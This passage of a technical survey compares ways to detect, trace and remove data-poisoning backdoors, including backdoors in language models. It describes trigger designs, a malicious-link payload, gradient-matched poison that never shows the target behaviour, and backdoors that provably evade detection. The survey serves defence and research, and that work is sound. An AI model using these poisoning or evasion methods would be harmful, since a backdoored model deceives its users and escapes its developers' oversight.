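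Splitting the corpus by topic would probably scatter the poisoned documents, because in this study they began with ordinary text on many subjects. Splitting would help if most of the poison fell into one part, as it does when a scan examines a classifier's target class. Methods that look for isolated examples do not need the poison to form a visible group of its own. Huang and colleagues' scan of captioned images worked when 0.01% of the data was poisoned, although that is still about 60 times the share in the largest model's training data here.

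A scan can stop an attack without finding every poisoned document. Since 100 documents were too few for this attack to work, removing 150 of the 250 would have stopped it, which is a recall of 60%. An attacker who planted 1,000 documents would raise the required recall to 90%. A simple filter for unreadable text would probably have caught these documents, but it would not catch poison written in fluent prose.

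### Two detectors for fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so a few hundred poisoned examples make up a larger share. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) introduced a detector called GraCeFul, and *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposed an alternative. Both methods compute a gradient for each example with respect to the model's output layer, which turns the final representation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Neither requires training a model on the suspect data first.

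GraCeFul uses a discrete cosine transform to express each gradient as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It then sorts the transformed gradients into two clusters using hierarchical clustering, which typically merges the most similar groups repeatedly. It discards the data in the smaller cluster as poison, which assumes that less than half of the data is poison.

GradSentry scores each example separately:

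1. Compute the gradient matrix *G* for the example. To save time, keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values of *G*, σ₁ to σ₁₆, which measure how strong the gradient is in each of its main directions.
3. Divide each singular value by their sum to get *p*ⱼ, then calculate the spectral entropy, H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ / log 16.
4. Estimate the distribution of these scores across the dataset, find the low point between the clean peak and the poison peak, and flag every example above it. If there are no two clear peaks, use a threshold of 0.7.

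The entropy is close to 0 if one direction dominates the gradient and equals 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy than clean ones. They explain that a poisoned example has to preserve the model's normal behaviour and teach the trigger, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

The formula for the gradient suggests a simpler explanation. For the output layer,

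G = Σₜ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ,

where the sum runs over the tokens that count towards the loss. As in the last-layer gradient for classifiers, pₜ − eₜ is the error in the predicted probabilities and hₜ is the representation. Each token can add at most one direction to the gradient. The tests used question-answering datasets, where correct answers are usually short, and every poisoned answer included an extra phrase telling the user to click a malicious link. GradSentry may therefore partly be measuring how long and unexpected the answer is. If so, it could miss a backdoor whose responses look like ordinary ones.

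Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on four datasets with 10% poison. They used four kinds of trigger: rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words spread over several parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. After filtering with GradSentry, the attack success rate was 0% in all 16 tests. The precision figures in the table are derived from the recall and F1 scores (F1 combines precision and recall) that Zhao and colleagues report.

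| Dataset | GradSentry, precision | GradSentry, recall | GraCeFul, precision | GraCeFul, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 54–58% | 100% | 100% | 89–90% |
| FreebaseQA | over 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CoQA | 99% | 100% | 100% | 99–100% |
| NQ | 95% | 100% | 100% | 98–100% |

GradSentry never missed poison, but on WebQA it flagged 8% to 10% of the clean examples. GraCeFul flagged essentially no clean examples in any test, which makes it the better choice for identifying a supplier. GraCeFul missed about a tenth of the poison in WebQA, but what remained was too little to keep the backdoor working.

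GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% for every poisoning rate between 1% and 90%, but GraCeFul's average F1 score fell to 50% or less once more than half of the data was poison, which makes the smaller cluster the clean one.

The lowest poisoning rate in these tests, 1%, is about 6,000 times the share of poison in the largest pretraining experiment. GradSentry's lowest false-alarm rate was about one in 4,500 clean examples, on FreebaseQA. At that false-alarm rate, a scan of the 13-billion-parameter model's roughly 155 million documents would flag about 34,000 clean documents along with the 250 poisoned ones. Deleting every flagged document would remove only 0.02% of the corpus, but fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be poisoned. Zhao and colleagues did not test GradSentry on pretraining data.

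### Spectral signatures on program code

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* examines how well the older spectral signature method works for models that summarise Python functions. The attacker adds a trigger to a function, such as code that never runs or a renamed variable, and pairs the function with a false summary about loading safely from disk. Without a defence, the attack always succeeded, even when 1% of the training data was poisoned.

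Researchers working on code models usually score examples along the ten directions of greatest variation, instead of only the top one, and delete 1.5 times as many examples as are poisoned. The paper compares this setting with 27 others, which vary the number of directions, the model that supplies the representations, and the share of data deleted. Each cell shows attack success after retraining, first with the usual setting and then with the best one.

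| Trigger | 1% poison | 5% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same code every time | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Randomly varied code | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

The choice of setting sometimes decided whether the defence worked, but the researchers found the best setting by retraining the model and running the attack, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do. The number of directions mattered most at the lowest poisoning rate, 1%, where attack success averaged 11% with ten or more directions and 98% with three or fewer. One would expect this if a small group of poisoned examples adds too little variance to show up in the top few directions.

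Recall poorly predicted whether the defence worked. Its rank correlation with the drop in attack success was 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that was clean. Recall does not measure how much poison the dataset started with. At 90% recall, a dataset with 10% poison still has ten times as many poisoned examples after filtering as one of the same size with 1%.

Even the share of remaining data that is clean can be a poor guide to attack success. In a small test with a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, that share was above 99.9% in all six runs, but attack success ranged from 12.5% to 100%. This fits Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

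### Tracing through representations

After a language model fails, a defender can compare training examples with the prompt and response from that failure. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called representation gradient tracing, or RepT. It uses the gradient with respect to the model's representation, rather than its weights as most influence methods do.

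For each example *z*, consisting of a prompt and a response, RepT joins two vectors into a signature:

s(z) = [h(z), g(z)].

The first vector, h(z), is the representation at the last token of the prompt and summarises the prompt. The second, g(z), is the gradient of the loss with respect to the representation at the first token of the response, and describes how that representation would have to change for the model to start giving that response. Both vectors come from the same layer, usually the one whose representations differ most from the previous layer's. The influence score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of the training example and the failure.

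To test RepT on a backdoor, Li and colleagues poisoned 250 of 5,000 instruction-following examples. Each poisoned prompt began with the letters "TY", and the response had a different sentiment from the original. They fine-tuned three models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the trigger worked more than 99% of the time. RepT's area under the precision–recall curve was 1.000 for all three, while the other methods, all based on weight gradients, scored between 0.04 and 0.11. A random ranking would score about 0.05.

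Li and colleagues attribute the poor scores of the other methods partly to response length. The gradient of an example is an average over its tokens, so short responses tend to have larger gradients, which alone can give them high scores. But a method that uses cosine similarity, which removes the effect of gradient size, also did badly on the backdoor. Another possible reason is that most of the tokens in a poisoned response teach the model ordinary language.

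RepT can also indicate which words in a training example influenced the model's output. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, including 100 with a false fact, such as that the symbol for silver is "Na". When a model repeated the false fact, RepT usually ranked the responsible examples near the top. In one case they examined, it picked out the token "Na" within those examples.

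In the backdoor test, every poisoned prompt and every failed prompt began with "TY", so searching for prompts that started with those letters would have found all the poison. A perfect score on this test therefore does not show that RepT can distinguish examples that caused the failure from examples that merely resemble it.

### Harmless examples with the same trigger

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li and colleagues tested this distinction by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on school science questions and planting a backdoor that worked only when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Other training examples paired the same trigger in a different context with the correct answer. The model gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of prompts that had both the trigger and the required context, and stayed about 94% accurate when either was missing.

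The table shows how well several methods separated the poison from the rest of the data, and what share of the harmless examples containing the trigger they wrongly selected. Influence methods estimate how training examples affect a single number, so the researchers tried TracIn with numbers computed from different parts of the model's output.

| Method | Area under the precision–recall curve | Harmless trigger examples selected |
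|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.11 | 10.2% |
| Similarity of representations | 0.49 | 21.2% |
| TracIn, whole response | 0.48 | 2.9% |
| TracIn, explanation only | 0.10 | 11.8% |
| TracIn, answer token only | 0.87 | 0.1% |

Selecting training examples by the similarity of their representations turned up twice as many harmless examples containing the trigger as selecting at random. It found examples that resembled the failure, whether or not they had taught the model the wrong answer. Li and colleagues did not include RepT in this test. RepT also uses the gradient at the start of the response, which should help distinguish harmful examples from harmless ones when their answers differ, but nobody has shown that this is enough.

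TracIn worked best when the researchers used it to trace only the wrong answer. After they removed the highest-scoring 10% of examples and retrained the model, attack success fell from 80.9% to about 5%, with little change in ordinary accuracy. When they traced the whole response, the many tokens of ordinary explanation probably outweighed the one token that mattered.

The best part of the output to base scores on depends on what went wrong. In a separate test, some training examples had false answers and others had explanations that did not match the question. Scores based on the answer found the false answers well, but a simpler gradient method found the mismatched explanations much better with scores based on the explanation (0.60) than with scores based on the answer (0.24). A defender who has seen the failure knows which part of the output was wrong and can choose accordingly, while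 a defender scanning before deployment does not have this information.

Focusing on the answer was not enough by itself, since three other gradient methods scored at most 0.22 in the backdoor test. One of them uses only the finished model, whereas TracIn also uses earlier checkpoints, which may again preserve a signal that fades once the model has learned the poison well. Li and colleagues saw the same overall trend with two other models.

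### Attribution against simpler tools

Attribution is not always the best way to find bad training data. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares attribution methods with simpler alternatives at choosing useful training data, finding unsafe examples, and tracing facts to their source. No method was best at all three.

For the second task, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations and gave each attribution method other unsafe examples to start from. They then made the task harder by adding safe examples that resembled the unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the average area under the precision–recall curve. WildGuard and Llama Guard are language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. LESS, like GAS, compares the directions of gradients.

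| Method | Without look-alikes | With look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| Similarity of representations, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The look-alikes hardly affected the classifiers, but they caused errors in the methods that compare training examples with known bad ones. A refusal shares its subject and much of its wording with a harmful answer, so these methods can confuse the two. The filter behind SafeTulu also removed some refusals. A safety classifier is therefore the better tool for openly harmful content. It would not help with the false code summaries or the change of sentiment in the RepT test, because nothing in those responses is unsafe by itself.

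Attribution did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the training data, such as "Microsoft" with "Google", to make the relevant examples harder to find by matching words. On a model with one billion parameters, LESS placed 50% of the relevant examples among its top 50 results, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for BM25, a standard keyword search. On Llama 3.1 8B, however, representation similarity matched the best gradient method, at about 63%.

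Different methods can also give a defender different lists of suspect training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on different information, such as gradients and shared words, agreed little in how they ranked the training data, and the level of agreement depended on the task. A defender can settle such a disagreement by retraining without each group of suspect examples and checking whether the failure disappears.

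### Behaviour that never appears in the training text

In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model can learn a secret response to a secret prompt even if neither appears in its training text. Searching the corpus for the prompt or the response would therefore find nothing, and a content filter would have no example of the behaviour to flag.

Bouaziz and colleagues searched for sequences of tokens whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret prompt and response, much as Witches' Brew does with images. Less than 0.005% of the training tokens had to be poison. Gradient-based attribution might find this poison, because the attack depends on the gradients being similar, but they did not test this. A filter for strange text might also catch it, since an optimiser chose the tokens without regard to meaning. The secret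 responses were only one to five tokens long, and a token counted as learned if it was among the model's 20 most likely continuations, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could teach a long or complicated behaviour this way.

### Tracing a failure that nobody planted

In all the traceback experiments above, researchers planted the bad examples themselves and knew what a correct trace would find. Goodfire's repair of OLMo 2 7B is closer to a real investigation, because the examples that led the model to comply with harmful requests came from its ordinary preference data, with no sign that an attacker had planted them. The case supports using traceback to repair a language model but does not test whether traceback can find poison that an attacker has tried to hide.

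## Access, cost and records each approach needs

Goodfire could trace the change in OLMo 2 7B because the model's developer publishes its training data. In most investigations, the defender has only what the developer kept. The table compares what a typical scan needs with what three traceback methods need.

| | Scanning | Clustering and elimination | TracIn and GAS | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
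| Training data | As used | As used | As used | As used, in the original order |
| Model | Usually one trained on the suspect data | Final weights | Several checkpoints | Enough to replay every training step |
| Training code and settings | Only to retrain | Yes | Learning rates | Yes, including random seeds |
| Amount of poison | An estimate or upper limit | At most half of the data | For GAS, few enough examples to stand out | No estimate |
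| Failed input and wrong output | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"As used" means the examples and labels the model trained on. If an attacker alters the data between collection and training, a copy saved at collection will not contain the poison.

Scanning has the fewest requirements, but a defender can only guess how much of the data is poisoned. Clustering and elimination avoids that guess, but it requires working training code because it fine-tunes a copy of the model for every cluster it tests. Shan and colleagues assume that the model's owner, or a third party the owner trusts, runs the analysis.

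### Paying per dataset or per incident

Scanning uses compute on every dataset, whether or not it is poisoned. The spectral signatures method requires training the model twice, which is practical for a small classifier but roughly doubles the compute needed to train a large language model. GraCeFul and GradSentry skip the first training run but still compute a gradient for every example. Searching for the strongest feature takes far more compute because it requires training many networks.

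Clustering and elimination requires almost nothing until a failure occurs, apart from storing the data and the model. Shan and colleagues timed it on a machine with one Titan X graphics card. Tracing one failure took 2 minutes with 762 face photographs, 11 minutes for BadNets on CIFAR-10, and 209 minutes with VGGFace's 2.6 million photographs. Tracing a triggerless attack on CIFAR-10 took about 20 minutes because it needed more passes.

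The running time grows in proportion to the number of training examples. On VGGFace, clustering took 83% of the time. Clustering is easy to divide between machines, and five machines finished in 50 minutes.

After 15 days on ImageNet, the influence function had not finished and had used about 600 times as much GPU time as clustering and elimination needed to trace a BadNets failure on the same dataset.

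If a developer trains 20 models and poison causes one of them to fail, scanning requires 20 scans, while traceback requires one investigation and 20 sets of stored records. A traceback can therefore be much slower than a scan and still use less computing overall. This comparison leaves out the harm done by the failure itself, which for a traffic-sign reader or a malware filter could easily outweigh the computing costs.

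### Costs for large language models

Full gradients for a large model take too much space to store. For a model with seven billion weights, one gradient takes 14 GB at two bytes per number, so the gradients of 2.2 million training examples would fill about 31 petabytes.

*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compresses each gradient in much the same way as SimpleLoRIF, which processed its dataset in about an hour with a far smaller model. LoRIF also keeps an approximate correction for curvature. For each of two public models, the researchers built a smaller and a larger searchable index of gradients for the fine-tuning data. They used one H200 GPU for OLMo 3 7B and two for Apertus 70B.

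| Model | Training examples | Time to build the index | Storage | Time to score 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, smaller index | 2.2 million | 68 hours | 81 GiB | 36 seconds |
| OLMo 3 7B, larger index | 2.2 million | 72 hours | 647 GiB | 470 seconds |
| Apertus 70B, smaller index | 3.8 million | 186 hours | 334 GiB | 222 seconds |
| Apertus 70B, larger index | 3.8 million | 200 hours | 1,335 GiB | 844 seconds |

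The larger indexes gave better results. After one extra training step on the top-ranked examples, the probability of the model's response rose about twice as much with the larger index as with the smaller one for OLMo, and about one and a half times as much for Apertus. These tests used ordinary data without planted poison.

Almost all the time in gradient-based tracing goes into computing a gradient for every training example, which needs only the finished model. A developer who keeps the model and the data can therefore wait for a failure before building an index. If there is only one failure to explain, the index may not be worth storing. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that can pass the training data through the model once, score each example against the failure, and keep only the scores.

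Pretraining data takes much more time and storage to index. At the speed measured for OLMo, indexing 260 billion tokens, the amount Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, would take at least 7,800 hours on one H200 and about 9 TiB of storage. Li and colleagues tested only fine-tuning data. They point out that computing these gradients requires substantial computation relative to training when a model sees its training data only a few times.

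Attribution can run on even larger models, at least for small amounts of data. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four H200s. Each run covered only 512 sequences of 512 tokens, so the experiment shows that the calculation fits in memory but gives little indication of the resources needed to trace a failure through a full dataset.

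### Decisions made before the incident

A developer cannot recreate most of the missing records after a failure, so the records it chooses to keep limit which traceback methods it can use and how accurate they can be. Quirke and colleagues compared four attribution methods on GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They measured accuracy by rank correlation with the results of retraining 400 models on different subsets of the data.

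| Method | What the defender needs besides the data | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Enough to replay every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final model | 0.18 |

TrackStar also compresses the gradients, which probably explains some of its lower score. As in the earlier accuracy tests, none of the data was poison.

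MAGIC needs to save the model at only some training steps. Quirke and colleagues added a version that saves a number of states proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so a run of 10,000 steps needs on the order of 100. The original version stores fewer states but repeats more of the computation.

At two bytes per weight, an ordinary checkpoint takes up about 14 GB for a model with seven billion parameters and 140 GB for one with 70 billion. Ten checkpoints of the 70-billion-parameter model would need 1.4 TB, about as much as the larger Apertus index.

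The developer also has to choose which checkpoints to save before knowing what the attack will be. Rose and colleagues save theirs at regular intervals and warn that this may work poorly if the model learns the backdoor very early or very late in training.

The developer can also save gradients during training. The software by Liu and colleagues can do this without changes to the training code. But each saved gradient reflects the model as it was when it processed that example, so if the developer saves only these gradients, the scores will depend on the order of the data. Hammoudeh and Lowd found this problem in one version of TracIn.

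Rose and colleagues note that privacy laws may require data owners to delete their data after training. Traceback by clustering and elimination would then be impossible, because it needs the training examples both to form clusters and to fine-tune the model. Methods that compare gradients can still work if the developer computed and stored the gradients before the deletion.

Finally, tracing a failure requires the failed input, saved exactly as the model received it. A user's description of a misread road sign is not enough, since the trigger may be a detail the user did not notice. For a language model, the record should include the full prompt, any documents the model read, the complete response and the model version. The service has to keep these records long enough to trace failures that customers report weeks later.

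### From a training example to its source

Traceback produces a list of training examples, but the defender needs provenance records to learn who supplied them. Shan and colleagues point out that data often passes through several layers of collectors, labellers and brokers, so a record of the last seller may not identify the attacker.

The records should cover each handover of the data, ideally with a copy or checksum taken at the time. If a supplier's original file has no trigger but the training copy does, somebody altered it later, and investigators should examine the systems that handled it in between. Without this comparison, the defender could blame an honest supplier for a breach of the developer's own server.

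An attacker who can alter the data may also be able to alter the records. Shan and colleagues say provenance records must be accurate and tamper-resistant, and consider how to achieve this an open problem. They also want a person to confirm the result before anyone takes lasting action against a supplier.

### Training data that the model's owner cannot see

In federated learning, contributors keep their data and send only changes to the model, so a server cannot trace a failure to individual examples. It can still trace the failure to contributors if it saved their updates. Jia and colleagues, whose work appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, call their method for this FLForensics. The server saves the shared model and every contributor's update at regular intervals, by default every ten rounds. After a failure, it gives contributor *i* the score

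sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ⟨∇L(ẑ; wₜ), gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾⟩,

where the sum runs over the saved rounds in which the contributor took part. Here wₜ is the shared model in round *t*, αₜ is the learning rate, gₜ⁽ⁱ⁾ is the contributor's update, and *ẑ* is again the failed input with its wrong label. The formula is like TracIn's, with a contributor's update in place of a training example's gradient. A high score means that the contributor's updates pushed the model towards the mistake.

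The server also calculates the second score described earlier, which measures each contributor's influence on random noise, then groups contributors by both scores. Among the groups that pushed the model towards the mistake, it flags those with relatively little influence on the noise. Across five datasets and three attacks, this method correctly classified between 95% and 100% of contributors.

The saved models and updates took up between 3 and 22 GB in these experiments, which used small models. Storage grows with the size of the model, the number of contributors and the number of saved rounds. For CIFAR-10, the server saved 150 rounds with 100 contributors, and doing the same for a model with seven billion parameters would take about 210 TB. Saving fewer rounds may be enough. With only ten saved rounds, Jia and colleagues still found every malicious contributor and wrongly flagged three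 of the 80 honest ones.

FLForensics requires the server to see each contributor's updates. In the private setting that Rose and colleagues study, several servers train the model on encrypted shares of the data, and no single server sees an example or its gradient. Their system, UTrace, computes last-layer gradients at selected checkpoints during training. It multiplies each one by a random matrix *G* that makes it much shorter but preserves inner products on average:

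E[(Gu)ᵀ(Gv)] = uᵀv.

After a failure, the servers use these compressed gradients to score each example with a version of GAS, then average each contributor's highest scores, usually the top 32.

Gradient scores have an advantage over unlearning when several contributors supply the same poison, because a score does not depend on the number of other copies.

UTrace identified nearly all the malicious contributors in the BadNets tests described earlier, but it did much worse on Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack. It identified the malicious contributor half the time when there was one, and none of them when there were four. It still always ranked a malicious contributor first, but it was difficult to set a threshold that would catch the malicious contributors without accusing honest ones.

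Privacy also makes the preparation slow. For CIFAR-10, computing the gradients took 374 hours if the servers followed the protocol and 1,372 hours with protection against servers that might break it. Each trace took between 44 seconds and about 3.6 minutes on a fast local network, but up to six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

### When the data is clean or unavailable

Neither approach can find a backdoor that did not come from the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could return an accurate model that approves any application with a tiny change made to it, such as a different last digit in the requested amount, and sell applicants the right change to make.

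One construction adds a backdoor to any finished model without using its training data. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only someone with the secret key can produce. A defender who can only send inputs to the altered model and observe its answers has no practical way to find an input on which it differs from the original.

Other constructions use the correct training algorithm on clean data, but replace the random numbers used in training with specially chosen ones. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and all the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple types of model, one a neural network with a single hidden layer, and leave open whether the proof extends to other common training methods.

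Neither case involves poisoned data, so a scan would find none. Traceback could even mislead, because the signature backdoor survives further training by gradient descent and the model could make the same mistake after unlearning any part of its data. Clustering and elimination might then rule out every cluster tested without showing that the cause lay elsewhere.

Retraining on the same data with new random seeds would be more informative. If the failure disappears in several such runs, the cause is probably the original training process or a later change to the weights.

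Both approaches also need the training data, but a company that downloads an open-weight model usually receives only the final weights. Quirke and colleagues note that the developers of Llama and Qwen do not provide intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can use MAGIC and SOURCE only on their own fine-tuning of these models. The company can scan and trace the data it adds, but would need the original developer's help to trace a backdoor planted earlier.

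The remaining option is to search the model itself for triggers, as Neural Cleanse does. However, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a search cannot find their signature backdoor if the defender can only query the model, and cannot find their other backdoors even if the defender has full access.

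## Removing the poison and combining the two approaches

Flagging examples does not change the model, so the developer still has to undo their effect, usually by deleting them and retraining. Whether this works depends on how much poison went unflagged and how many clean examples were flagged by mistake.

### Retraining after finding only part of the poison

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a small white pattern on 500 CIFAR-10 training images, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same label. They then deleted between 10% and 100% of these images, chosen at random, and retrained the network from scratch.

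Deleting less than 80% of the poison did not weaken the backdoor. More than 100 poison images remained, enough to teach the new network the trigger. The trend was similar when the researchers poisoned only 100 images, so a few dozen remaining images may be enough for this backdoor. But in the experiments by Tran and colleagues, 57 planted plane images were too few to restore a one-pixel backdoor. The number needed varies with the attack and the training procedure, and a developer does not know it in advance.

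Goel and colleagues also tried a manipulation without a trigger, in which they labelled half the cats as dogs and half the dogs as cats. The more of these bad labels they deleted, the better retraining worked. A backdoor is closer to all or nothing, because once a network has seen enough examples to learn the trigger, further examples add little.

In these tests, the identified poison was a random sample, as if the developer had carefully inspected a random part of the dataset. Traceback tends to find the examples that contribute most to the failure, so it can stop an attack by finding a much smaller share of the poison. Deleting the 97 Witches' Brew images that Δ-Influence found stopped that attack, although 403 other poisoned images remained.

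### Editing the model from a few known examples

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) edits the trained model directly, so the model can't relearn the trigger from the remaining poison. SSD shrinks the weights that matter much more for the known poison than for the training data as a whole. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, it removed the backdoor even when they had identified only 10% of the poison. However, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

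SSD did not remove the effect of the mislabelled cats and dogs. Goel and colleagues found that the backdoor poison depended heavily on a few weights, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many. Shrinking a few weights can therefore remove a backdoor but not a general confusion between two classes.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, developed a version of SSD that does less damage. It has four steps:

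1. For each weight θᵢ, estimate how strongly the model's output depends on it. Do this once for the known poison and once for the whole training set, using Ωᵢ = (1/N) Σₖ |∂‖f(xₖ; θ)‖ / ∂θᵢ|, where *f* is the model's output and *N* is the number of examples.
2. Select every weight for which Ωᵢ(known poison) > α Ωᵢ(training set).
3. Multiply each selected weight by Ωᵢ(training set) / Ωᵢ(known poison), or leave it unchanged if this ratio is above 1.
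4. Check how often the edited model still gives the known poison the attacker's label. If the rate is above 20% of its original value, return to the original weights, lower α and repeat from step 2.

The training set in step 1 still contains the undiscovered poison, but usually too little to affect the average much. The method stops at 20% instead of zero because some poisoned images may really belong to the attacker's chosen class, and forcing the model to classify those images differently would damage the model.

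Earlier versions of SSD used other importance estimates, including one based on the square of the output's length. Squaring produces more values close to zero. When a weight's importance to the whole training set is wrongly estimated as almost zero, the ratio becomes very large and the method shrinks a weight that the model needs. Schoepf and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out the square.

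The table shows their average results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. "Healed" means accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of that of a network retrained without any poison. The first two result columns average over tests in which the defender knew between 10% and 100% of the poison. In the last two, the defender knew only one poisoned image.

| Repair | Healed | Change in ordinary accuracy (points) | Healed, one known image | Change in ordinary accuracy, one known image (points) |
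|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 0 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining | 40.7% | 0.0 | 19.5% | +0.1 |
| SSD | 83.4% | −5.7 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Potion | 93.7% | −1.4 | 68.0% | −1.3 |

Potion is also faster than retraining. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, it took 11 seconds, compared with 141 seconds for retraining. A developer could use it to repair a deployed model while searching for the remaining poison. But every example identified as poison in this benchmark really was poison, which is rarely true of the lists that scans and traceback produce.

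### Repairs that tolerate clean examples on the list

Li and colleagues tested five repairs on the lists of images flagged by Δ-Influence. These lists contained enough of the poison to stop the attacks, but most of the images were clean. The table compares the outcomes with those of Goel and colleagues, whose lists contained only poison but were often incomplete.

| Repair | What it does | Incomplete list, all poison | Sufficient list, mostly clean images |
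|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without the flagged examples | Backdoor stays until at least 80% is found | Works, little accuracy lost |
| Continued training | Trains the existing model further on the remaining data | Performs poorly | Works, little accuracy lost |
| SSD | Shrinks weights linked to the flagged examples | Works from 10% found, at a cost in accuracy | Works, but loses accuracy |
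| SCRUB | Pushes the model away from its old answers on the flagged examples, then trains on the rest | Performs poorly | Works, but loses accuracy |
| Bad teacher | Makes the model imitate a random network on the flagged examples | Performs poorly | Fails |

Retraining and continued training only leave out the flagged images, so each false positive removes just one example from training. SSD and SCRUB make the model forget what it learned from the flagged images, including anything useful from clean images flagged by mistake. Li and colleagues recommend retraining or continued training. On Imagenette, continued training preserved noticeably more accuracy than retraining.

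A developer who has confirmed a handful of poisoned images can therefore try Potion. If thousands of images are flagged and most are probably clean, the developer should delete them and retrain, because Potion is based on SSD and clean images on its list could well make it damage the model too.

A developer who has observed a failure can check the repair by rerunning the input that triggered it, but one who has only scanned the data has no such input to test.

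### What a false positive costs

When a scan flags a false positive, the developer usually loses one clean example. Li and colleagues' removal tests on Witches' Brew give a rough idea of how this affects accuracy. When they deleted everything Δ-Influence flagged in CIFAR-10, including about 2,800 clean images, the retrained network scored 91.0% on ordinary test images. When they deleted only the poison it missed, and no clean images, the score was 92.2%. On CIFAR-100, the two scores were 71.9% and 72.8%. Losing 5% to 8% of the data thus lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, although the loss could be greater for rare kinds of image if most of them are flagged.

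In traceback, a false positive can lead to an honest supplier being accused. Suppose that 90 honest suppliers each provided 500 of the 45,000 clean images in a CIFAR-10 set with 10% poison. Clustering and elimination wrongly flagged about 25 clean images in that setting. If these were spread at random, about 20 honest suppliers would have at least one flagged image. At Δ-Influence's false-alarm rate of about one in 21 clean images, each of the 90 suppliers would have about 24 flagged images.

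A developer should therefore compare the share of each supplier's data that the method flagged, and not treat a single flag as evidence of guilt. This comparison can still mislead, because false alarms are not random. If the model's wrong answer was "bird", the method is more likely to flag genuine pictures of birds than pictures of trucks, so an honest supplier of bird pictures will look worse than the others.

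An attacker could also deliberately cause a false accusation by crafting an input that the model misclassifies and that traceback wrongly links to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues call this a false flag attack. They expect it to be harder than an ordinary test-time attack, because the attacker needs access to the training data and has to control both the model's answer and the examples it appears to depend on. Their method correctly attributed 2,000 test-time attacks to causes other than poison, but none of those attacks was designed to frame anyone.

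Retraining without the supplier's flagged examples would not show whether an attacker had framed the supplier. If the failure depends on those examples, it will disappear whether or not the supplier did anything wrong. Shan and colleagues say that assigning blame requires reliable provenance records, and that a person should confirm the finding before anyone makes a lasting decision. In the meantime, the developer can set the suspect data aside and repair the model, since both steps are easy to reverse.

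### How each approach can help the other

**Traceback can show how much data to delete after a scan.** A developer who has observed a failure can keep deleting until the error disappears, as Hammoudeh and Lowd do with GAS scores, whereas one who is only scanning has to guess the amount of poison. A stricter cut-off deletes less clean data but may require more rounds of retraining. The same stopping rule could work with the scores from spectral signatures. The wrong answer also shows which class to search, so in the running example the developer could delete 750 "bird" images instead of 7,500 images from all ten classes.

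The procedure runs until it fixes the failed input. The developer should also test other inputs with the trigger, since Hammoudeh and Lowd's image backdoor still worked 11.9% of the time after they used one failure to clean the data. If an attack affects only a single input, they suggest the simpler repair of adding a rule that overrides the model's answer for that input, without deleting any data.

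**Poison that traceback finds can help the developer find more.** If the flagged images share a visible trigger, the developer can search the whole dataset for it. They can also check everything from the same supplier, which works even if the other poison looks different.

Training a detector on the poison already found is harder. Goel and colleagues note that it should be easy when the manipulation is obvious and there are many known examples, but may be impossible when the manipulation is subtle and the known examples are few. They illustrate the difficulty with one of their own tests, in which the defender had 500 known poisoned images, each described by 3,072 numbers.

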